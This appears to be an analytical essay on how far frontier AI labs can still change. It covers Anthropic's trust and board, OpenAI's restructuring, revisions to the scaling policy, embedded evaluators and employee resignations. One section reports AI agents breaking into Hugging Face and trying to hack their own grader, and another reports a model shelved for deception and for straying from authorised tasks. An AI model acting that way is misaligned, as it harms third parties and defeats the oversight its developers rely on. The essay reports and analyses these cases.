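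The trustees' power is indirect. The registration statement denies them any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can replace directors who approve a dangerous release, but they do not approve releases. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said he had not seen an explicit requirement that the board make release decisions either (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), the trust does get advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

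In early October the trust did not even have its majority on the board, because one of its four directors had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. According to loops, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees had the power to restore their majority with one appointment but had not used it.

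The trust is also still changing. Four of its five seats are filled, and two of the trustees joined in or after June 2026: Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The others are Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body, and the trustees' careers support that description. Since the trustees choose their successors, the next few appointments could set the trust's character for a long time.

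### Who can overrule the trust?

A trust is a weak check on anyone who can dissolve it, so the rules for amending Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust matter as much as the rules for electing directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a supermajority of stockholders could then amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had included this power as a failsafe against the trustees, and the required majority was to rise over time. In June, Fortune (2026) described a similar power for investors. In October, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal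 article, also described a trust with enormous influence and undisclosed terms.

Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees would presumably join them by voting their Class E shares, which Popular AI says carry votes on specified protections. Business Standard had relayed an earlier report that these shares would break ties on some corporate issues.

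If Mowshowitz is right, a power that investors once had now depends on people who work at the company. Shareholders who wanted more profit would find it hard to get rid of the trust. But the trustees would be in a weak position in a dispute with the founders if most employees sided with the founders. That is quite likely when the founders hired them and the dispute is over something that would reduce the value of employees' shares.

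### Closed to outsiders, open to a few insiders

An activist fund could buy every Class A share on the market and still lose a general vote to founders who vote together, so most outsiders can no longer change Anthropic's legal structure. Stokel-Walker thinks even insiders would find it very difficult to change, because several parties must agree.

Anthropic's policies are easier to change. Four people make a majority on its seven-member board, and two of the seven, Dario and Daniela Amodei, already run the company. They could tighten or drop many safety rules without asking shareholders. Someone who hopes to change Anthropic's conduct therefore has very few people to persuade, which is an advantage if they will listen. But the same few people can reverse the decision a year later unless a contract or a law binds them.

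The founders' continued presence probably makes the culture more stable. In the Stanford data, firms that still had a founder in charge were far more likely to have kept their original employment model. The end of Anthropic's Class F share is therefore likely to be a new sensitive period. The trust would then be the most powerful body in the company, and its membership would matter much more than it does now.

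This degree of founder control is no longer unusual. According to data Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. At Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust above it, so its staff and outside critics have no separate body to appeal to. But Alphabet can pay for computing out of its large advertising profits, which gives its leaders more room to delay an AI product.

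OpenAI has given more formal power to a charity. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 per cent of it. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation can appoint and remove every director, a power recorded in an agreement with California's attorney general. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On paper, that is a more direct check than any Anthropic's trustees have.

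Using it may be harder. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on charity law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The exceptions include Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, who sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote. Ordinary release decisions still belong to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but he was back within four days.

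An IPO may also test OpenAI's structure. If investors disliked the structure enough to lower the share price, a critic quoted in Fortune would not be surprised to see the company go back to state officials to modify the 2025 agreement. OpenAI would for the first time have to choose between keeping the agreement intact and getting a better share price, and its choice would be good evidence of how firmly the structure binds it.

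### The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic

A government can put pressure on a lab that no shareholder could. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which can stop military contractors from using its products in their Pentagon work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

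Anthropic sued in two courts in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation under a separate statute while the case went on. The dispute continued after those rulings. In June Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public*, which introduced a CNBC report, still mentioned "ongoing tensions with the Pentagon", and in October Hoffman and colleagues put "Trump risk" in their headline about the registration statement. Contact also continued, and Dario Amodei was among the executives at Trump's press briefing on AI at the White House on 29 September.

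The contract gave the Pentagon little leverage over Anthropic, because it was worth at most just over 1 per cent of what the company took in during the third quarter of 2026. The designation was more dangerous, because it could scare off contractors with much larger budgets. Anthropic kept its two limits anyway, which is better evidence of a lasting rule than any statement of principle. But a smaller lab, or one about to run out of money, might have given in. OpenAI's agreement also meant that Anthropic alone could not decide what the military could do with AI.

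So far, government ties seem to have exposed Anthropic's norms to new pressure more than they have fixed them. Those ties might still fix the norms gradually. A lab that builds products for classified networks has to hire people with security clearances and learn what officials expect, and after some years its staff may stop seeing certain requests as controversial. Anthropic's directors and trustees already include Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and Fontaine, a former adviser to Senator John McCain. People with that background could make the company more willing to accommodate the government, or better at refusing it.

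Political pressure is also easier to reverse than a seven-year computing contract. The Pentagon used its position as a customer to demand fewer restrictions, and a later administration could do the same to demand more. An official who made safety testing a condition of every federal AI contract would have some influence over all the labs that wanted the work, even without a vote at any of them.

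## Have the labs changed course since they grew large, and what moved them?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each dropped or rewritten a major commitment since the start of 2025. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also gave outside evaluators new access, and each shelved or delayed a model. Companies with thousands of staff can evidently still change course, but it is less clear who can make them do so and how long a change lasts once the pressure eases.

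### Two promises that gave way to competition

In June 2018, after thousands of its employees objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published AI principles. In them, Google ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its parent, Alphabet, already had more than 80,000 employees, so staff could still influence the company after it had grown large.

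On 4 February 2025 Google removed both promises, which had lasted almost six years and eight months. It now promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer lists uses that it rules out. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another Google executive, described a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. Google's executives didn't need anyone else's consent to drop the promises and could restore them the same way, though each new military contract would make restoring them more awkward.

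Anthropic broke a broader promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. If a model passed a set threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. It had worked out the first sets of safeguards in detail but had written little about those for much more capable models.

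Anthropic gave up that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It now separates the precautions it plans to take whatever its rivals do from a more demanding set it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes non-binding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of its models, and in some circumstances outsiders must review the report.

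Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in an accompanying post. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but a longer laboratory trial had not settled whether the risk was high. Second, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards later models would need looked impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research institute, had said that the highest level of protection against theft was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

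Five weeks later, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic emphasized its rivals, arguing that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It had therefore abandoned its strictest promise because of the effects it expected from competition, before any rival had forced it to choose. The board, which approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could restore the promise in the same way.

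Anthropic's promise had real effects in the 29 months it lasted. The company says it sped up work on filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Much of the purpose was to make developers work urgently on precautions, as someone who helped devise such policies in 2023 recalls in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks, under laws that Anthropic helped to inspire but cannot repeal.

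Influence of this kind can also weaken rules. In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. GovAI prefers an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. It also worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

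The number of revisions is a poor guide to how stable the policy is. Anthropic revised it four times in the 19 weeks between version 3.0 and 8 July, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. Yet the central promise had survived three earlier revisions before a single one ended it. Following individual promises from one version to the next is a better way to tell whether a lab's rules last.

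### How state officials changed OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it set up a business under the charity's control, with a cap on what investors could earn. By late 2024 it wanted more money than it thought investors would provide on those terms, and in December it proposed a public benefit corporation in which the charity would own shares but give up control. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to invest up to $40 billion, but could halve that if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

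In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. An attorney general can go to court to protect a charity's assets, so either could have delayed the restructuring past SoftBank's deadline.

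OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, removing the cap on investors' returns. The two attorneys general agreed not to object in exchange for certain conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. The foundation kept its powers over directors and releases. OpenAI must also give officials advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

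The loosening will be harder to undo than the conditions. Investors now hold ordinary shares and are unlikely to accept a new cap on their returns. OpenAI could try to renegotiate the conditions, but only with officials who can take it to court.

OpenAI's legal structure was therefore still open to influence ten years after its founding, at least from two officials whose agreement the company needed by a certain date. They would probably have won much less with the same legal powers in a year when the company wanted nothing from them.

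### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In 2026 a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and the attack had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack into the system grading their work. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was the OpenAI incident. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the internet. Milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and he argued that every lab should act as if OpenAI's had happened to it. His second reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

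Amodei proposed that every lab accept embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. He also proposed that labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Nolan (2026) reported the promise on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The title's "permanent" is stronger than Amodei's own word, "ongoing".

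Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

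Cancelling a release is a bigger concession than rewriting a document, but a model that deceives people and strays from its task is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have shelved it for commercial reasons alone. The company also released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, soon afterward in November. OpenAI says stricter requirements are slowing its releases, but its executives still decide whether the next model meets them. Holding back a model that customers were eager to buy would be much better evidence of a change of course.

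### What the evaluators may publish

Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

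METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year on weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing.

Two weeks later METR published a much deeper investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

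Anthropic redacted nothing when the reviewers had seen one document, and a great deal when they had seen extensive private data. The first arrangement was not more open, despite having no redactions. The newer one is valuable because it lets METR disclose when Anthropic has used its right to redact, and whether an important finding rests on the missing material. Readers therefore know when evidence is missing, although they still cannot check it.

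In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy left the company to determine when its models had reached the threshold for automated research, so a second opinion on thresholds is useful.

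OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in mid-November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Asking for a delay is weaker than a veto, though the difference may be small if the assessed model is due out the following week.

Both companies use evaluators voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement, so the evaluators have a reason to be careful in their criticism even if nobody at either company threatens them. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess, but an evaluator without equity can still fear losing its access.

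### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei, the company's CEO, said that no security incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the delay.

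Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The company calls this an experiment, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic's executives could just as easily end the wait.

Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the other measure, a 14-day wait, extremely weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days to the whole process, and less if the company did other useful research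 in the meantime.

Both measures are small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. AP (2026) reported that METR found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if all work at Anthropic had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. The real delay affected one model, so the company probably lost less than six weeks of work.

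Still, Anthropic gave something up when it had new shareholders to please and, by its own account, faced no emergency. This is the best evidence so far that its pace is not completely fixed.

### Slowing down only if everyone does

Anthropic has made any larger slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. In his September essay, Amodei treats limits on the rate of progress as something for the labs to coordinate, and Mowshowitz found the same condition in the company's registration statement. Some commitments in version 3.1 of the scaling policy also apply only if Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI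 safely.

The condition is convenient for a company in the lead, because if every lab slowed down equally, the leader would stay in front. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

However, Amodei wanted labs to cooperate long before he had a lead to protect. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a 2017 podcast interview in which Amodei, then at OpenAI, said he hoped that competing AI organisations would cooperate on safety. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of labs might eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.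 Amodei's condition therefore looks like a belief he has sincerely held for years, even if it now also suits his company.

Outsiders cannot easily test a conditional promise, because the company doesn't have to act until its rivals meet the condition. Such a promise also limits what anyone can achieve by persuading one lab. Anthropic's leaders already say in public that AI is moving too fast, so convincing them of it would add little. Binding several labs at once, or assuring each of them that the others are complying, could achieve much more. METR might one day provide that assurance, since it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but only if the companies let it report enough of what it finds. Amodei expects some forms of coordination to raise legal difficulties, so the labs would also need government help.

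### Do only shocks, rivals and governments move the labs?

The table separates the two parts of OpenAI's restructuring, because they moved in opposite directions.

| Change | Date | Direction | Likely trigger | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance | February 2025 | Looser | Competition and national security | Google's executives |
| OpenAI removes the cap on investors' returns | October 2025 | Looser | Need for investment | OpenAI, but investors would resist |
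| OpenAI leaves its charity in control | May to October 2025 | Tighter than it had planned | Two attorneys general | OpenAI, if officials did not stop it |
| Anthropic drops its strictest safety promise | February 2026 | Looser, with more reporting | Expected competition and government inaction | Anthropic's board |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | September to October 2026 | Tighter | The Hugging Face incident and faster AI research | Anthropic |
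| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Tighter | Poor test results, soon after the incident | OpenAI's executives |
| OpenAI admits embedded assessors | November 2026 | Tighter | The incident, Anthropic's example and government pressure | OpenAI |
| Anthropic delays one model and adds a 14-day wait | November 2026 | Tighter | No single incident, according to Amodei | Anthropic's executives |

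On this evidence, investors belong on the list of what moves the labs. With them included, every row except the last has at least one plausible cause from the list, and often several. Before OpenAI announced its assessors, it had caused a serious incident and its main rival had let evaluators in. Companies had also pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic signed that accord before making its own announcement in October. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these mattered most.

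Timing alone is weak evidence of what moved the labs. The Hugging Face incident was already under investigation in August 2026, and prominent resignations and Anthropic's flotation followed in the autumn, so almost any decision that season would have come soon after a shock. Executives' stated reasons are not much better evidence, since a company may present a forced change as a matter of conscience, or blame its rivals for a change it wanted anyway.

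Shocks also do not explain what the labs chose to do. In two cases, a small organisation helped decide what form a lab's commitment took. When Amodei wanted a credible response to the Hugging Face incident, METR already had staff, methods and a year's experience reviewing his company's reports. If METR had not existed, Anthropic might have chosen a hotline or an advisory panel. The scaling policies of 2023 likewise began with a few people who worked out an idea and took it to the labs.

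Labs therefore respond to more than shocks, rivals and governments, but people without power over a lab seem to do best when they offer something its leaders already want. They have had much less success getting a lab to give up revenue or speed. Anthropic's six-week delay is a partial exception, and it came from a chief executive who had worried about the dangers of AI since at least 2013.

### How to tell whether the new commitments have lasted

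Google's weapons pledge lasted about 80 months and Anthropic's original safety promise about 29. Averaging the two would underestimate how long such commitments last, because the average leaves out promises that haven't been broken. But the two cases do suggest how a commitment ends. Google dropped its pledge years after the staff protest had died down, when military work had become more attractive. Anthropic dropped its promise when the government action it had hoped for did not come and keeping the promise looked likely to become expensive.

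The commitments of autumn 2026 are all less than three months old. The alarm that helped produce them has not faded, so there is no evidence yet that they will last once it does.

The most useful test for the evaluators would be a serious disagreement with a company. For example, METR might conclude just before an important release that a model was too dangerous, and publish this against the company's wishes. If METR's staff still had the same access six months later, the arrangement would have survived a conflict that the company might not want to repeat. Readers can also watch whether redactions begin to cover METR's conclusions as well as its evidence, and whether OpenAI's requests for delay tend to push assessments past a model's release date.

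Anthropic will find its 14-day wait hardest to keep if a rival takes a clear lead, because each day without its best model in the lab will then seem a greater loss. The wait will have held if Anthropic still observes it and an embedded evaluator confirms this. If Anthropic lengthens the wait while behind, that would be stronger evidence of a change in course than anything it has done so far. A comparable sign from OpenAI would be shelving a second model in a month without coverage of Hugging Face.

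## Can people inside the labs still change them?

A few executives made the final decision on almost every change at the labs since 2025, and they could usually have decided otherwise. Their employees see them every day, know what a new model can do before anyone outside does, and are expensive to replace. In the autumn of 2026, after two researchers left Anthropic, people who fear advanced AI began to argue in public about whether such employees should use their position or quit. Both sides think the technology could be catastrophic, but they disagree about how much the labs can still be changed, particularly by a worried employee.

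### The case for leaving

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published an open letter to researchers at the labs, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He concedes that they have vastly more information and resources than the public and could use them to do good. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. As a warning, he says that for years he played down colleagues' fears because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. Bengio has a stake in this because he wants people to join LawZero, his non-profit in Montreal, to which Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million.

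He quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years researching model training there and at OpenAI. In an interview with Time, which The Bhutanese reprinted, Coxon said he had discussed his decision with "many" colleagues, who broadly agreed that the industry was on a dangerous path. They stayed because of a kind of fatalism, having accepted that the race was happening, and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

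If that is accurate, persuading more employees of the danger would achieve little, because they already believe in it and doubt that they can do anything about it. The doubt could also be self-fulfilling, since a company whose employees think it cannot change will look rigid even if a determined group could change it. But Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and the colleagues he consulted may not have been typical.

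Shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says that competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety. He says many of his former colleagues feel trapped, because they fear that they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on but that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. Benton thinks that engineers could build the tools needed to hold AI progress at its present pace, but that companies lack the political will and the legal cover to agree to it. He doubts that the political will can develop while the public can't see inside the labs.

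Benton's choice blurs the line between working inside a lab and working outside it, because METR's embedded evaluators work inside Anthropic but can publish conclusions the company dislikes, which few employees could do safely.

Bengio and Benton object mainly to the labs' strategy and pace, which they think employees cannot change while the race continues. They say much less about whether a good researcher can improve a lab's safeguards, and neither claims that insiders are powerless.

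### What ten worried employees could do

The best argument for staying at a lab comes from *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025). Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research imagines a lab in a great hurry whose leaders say they care about the risks but don't act on them. Ten employees take seriously the possibility that the lab's AI systems will turn against it. Shlegeris thinks these employees could still collect evidence of danger, add safeguards that make it harder for a model to escape, and research how to make models trustworthy.

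A small group inside a lab would have to work within tight limits. Shlegeris supposes it might get 3 per cent of the company's computing power. Its safeguards must also make almost no work for anyone else, or colleagues will remove the safeguards. The company keeps the group because that is easier than firing it. Even so, he concludes that having ten such people is "much better than zero".

People who replied to the essay doubted parts of this. One said that almost every useful safeguard affects other people's work, and estimated the group's likely share of computing at about 0.3 per cent. That critic conceded that the ten might be able to check records of the company's internal AI use after the fact. Another warned that managers could withhold information from the group, or decide that worried people cause trouble and stop hiring them.

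The argument also weakens as a lab employs more worried people. A reply in the same discussion exempts Anthropic because many people there would already try to put reasonable safeguards in place, so one more person adds less. Shlegeris's argument for staying is therefore strongest at a careless lab, where a worried person would probably be least happy.

It also applies to some jobs much more than others. If a talented safety researcher leaves, the replacement may do the job less well, which would weaken the lab's safeguards. Losing a talented researcher who makes models more powerful slows the lab's progress instead, which is what Bengio wants. Coxon worked on making models more powerful and Benton worked on safety, so the case for Coxon's departure was easier to make.

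Staying at a lab can also change the employee. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude, tried to guard against this. Before he started, he agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably even if Anthropic's shares lost value. He admits that social pressure could still affect what he says and believes, and says that losing the freedom to write would be a strong reason to leave.

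Carlsmith doesn't think his decision to work at Anthropic depends on whether the company is good for the world overall, so long as his own work there is. He adds that a lab can help slow AI down, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation. On that view, someone who wants a slower race might still do the most good from inside a lab.

Many safety researchers choose to work inside the labs, but this is weak evidence that they are right to. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that money, status and friendships draw them there. The largest funder of AI safety work once spent heavily on a seat on OpenAI's board, young researchers value mentors from the labs, and some avoid criticising companies they may want to join. Douglas wants a mix of cooperation and outside pressure, and thinks the field has too little outside pressure.

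### Would the careful labs lose their lead?

Three weeks after Bengio's letter, the blogger Scott Alexander published the year's fullest argument against quitting. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) takes its title from "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for the view that worried companies should stop work and worried employees should resign, whatever everyone else does. Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause. If governments cannot arrange one, he wants the most safety-minded labs to lead. They would pause together for as long as their lead lasted, use their most advanced models for safety research, and release the result just before less careful rivals caught up.

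This plan needs worried people inside the labs. If they all resigned, the careful labs would have weaker safety teams and a smaller lead. Somebody also has to make sure the labs use their lead for safety when the time comes.

That last step would be the hardest test so far of whether a lab can still change. Its leaders would have to stop just as a rival was catching up and the finished product was most valuable. The closest precedent is Anthropic's six-week training delay in November, but no rival was about to overtake it then. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander accepts the risk that the companies would fail to agree on a joint pause.

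Several writers objected to more than the odds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compares Alexander's plan with an openly nationalistic call for America to win. He thinks the two are the same in practice, because in both, people who trust themselves build a dangerous technology as fast as they can. Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also thinks resigning while raising the alarm clearly works.

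The researcher Geoffrey Irving proposed a less drastic way to stop in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). A lab would pause on terms that suit its own teams, move people to safety research and products, and resume training if no other lab follows. Worried employees could ask for this without asking their employer to close, and would keep their jobs and access. Irving also doubts that it is easier to get a lab to promise to pause only when its rivals do. Keeping such a promise requires acting on ambiguous evidence about rivals, which companies seldom do.

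### Warnings from people who left and people who stayed

Coxon's resignation reached far more people than most. His post had more than 115 million views within about two days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so it was hard to accuse him of promoting the company's stock, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Timing helped as well. Fortune (2026) compared Coxon's departure with those of Geoffrey Hinton from Google in 2023 and of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI in 2024. There was hardly any public opposition to data centres then, but most Americans had turned against them by the spring of 2026, so Coxon's warning reached a public that was already hostile to the industry. The next resignation could have less effect if that mood passes, or because people have heard the warning before.

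Some of his colleagues agreed with him in public and kept their jobs, at least at first. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He also says the company has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

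Safety researchers had already debated what such statements could do. Some argued that if even a dozen respected people at one lab said openly that everyone, including their employer, ought to stop, their colleagues would find it easier to say so too, and eventually a chief executive might. Sceptics answered that most safety researchers have no public profile, and that an internal memo would reach the people who matter at less risk. They also feared that executives dealing with bad publicity would come to see the whole safety team as troublemakers and listen to it less on everything else.

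The events of 2026 support the optimists on whether people inside the labs will speak out. Bengio reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave speeches to the UN Security Council very similar to his own. Employees had already gone further than some sceptics expected. In July, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked the American government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatures from staff at frontier AI companies. The letter made a milder request than asking everybody to stop, so the count is limited evidence of how many would sign the stronger statement.

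The July letter is also poor evidence that staff can persuade their leaders, because many of the leaders already agreed with them. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed its aim as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A month later, on 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. This broke no promise, because the letter had asked for the means to slow down later. But people at a lab can evidently say much more than they could a few years ago without the lab acting much differently.

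### What staff have won

Employees have been most powerful when they wanted to keep their chief executive. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. He returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Brookings' *Researchers United*, a 2025 essay by a venture capitalist, cites this as one example of how much power AI researchers hold.

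The employees' letter is a strange example for anyone who hopes that staff will protect a lab's founding principles. The board existed to put OpenAI's mission above its profits, and the employees defeated it the first time it used its strongest power, firing the chief executive. Many probably believed they were saving the mission, since the directors had explained very little. But investors had also been preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal endangered that sale. Staff had reasons of principle, loyalty and money to sign, so we can't tell from the letter which they would have chosen if the three had conflicted.

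In February 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own companies to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The letter had more signatures than the one OpenAI employees signed in 2023, but from a far smaller share of the workforce, since Google alone has well over 100,000 employees. The signers also did not threaten to resign together.

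The Pentagon still designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI still took a contract. Anthropic kept its limits, but its executives had decided to before anyone at Google or OpenAI signed. In *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, an investor who writes as mhdempsey calls the letter a high-water mark. It concerned a simple moral issue with an obvious opponent, and he doubts that workers at several companies would ever unite over how to test a model for deception. The July letter is a partial counterexample, since its subject was fairly technical, but it required almost no sacrifice from the signers' employers.

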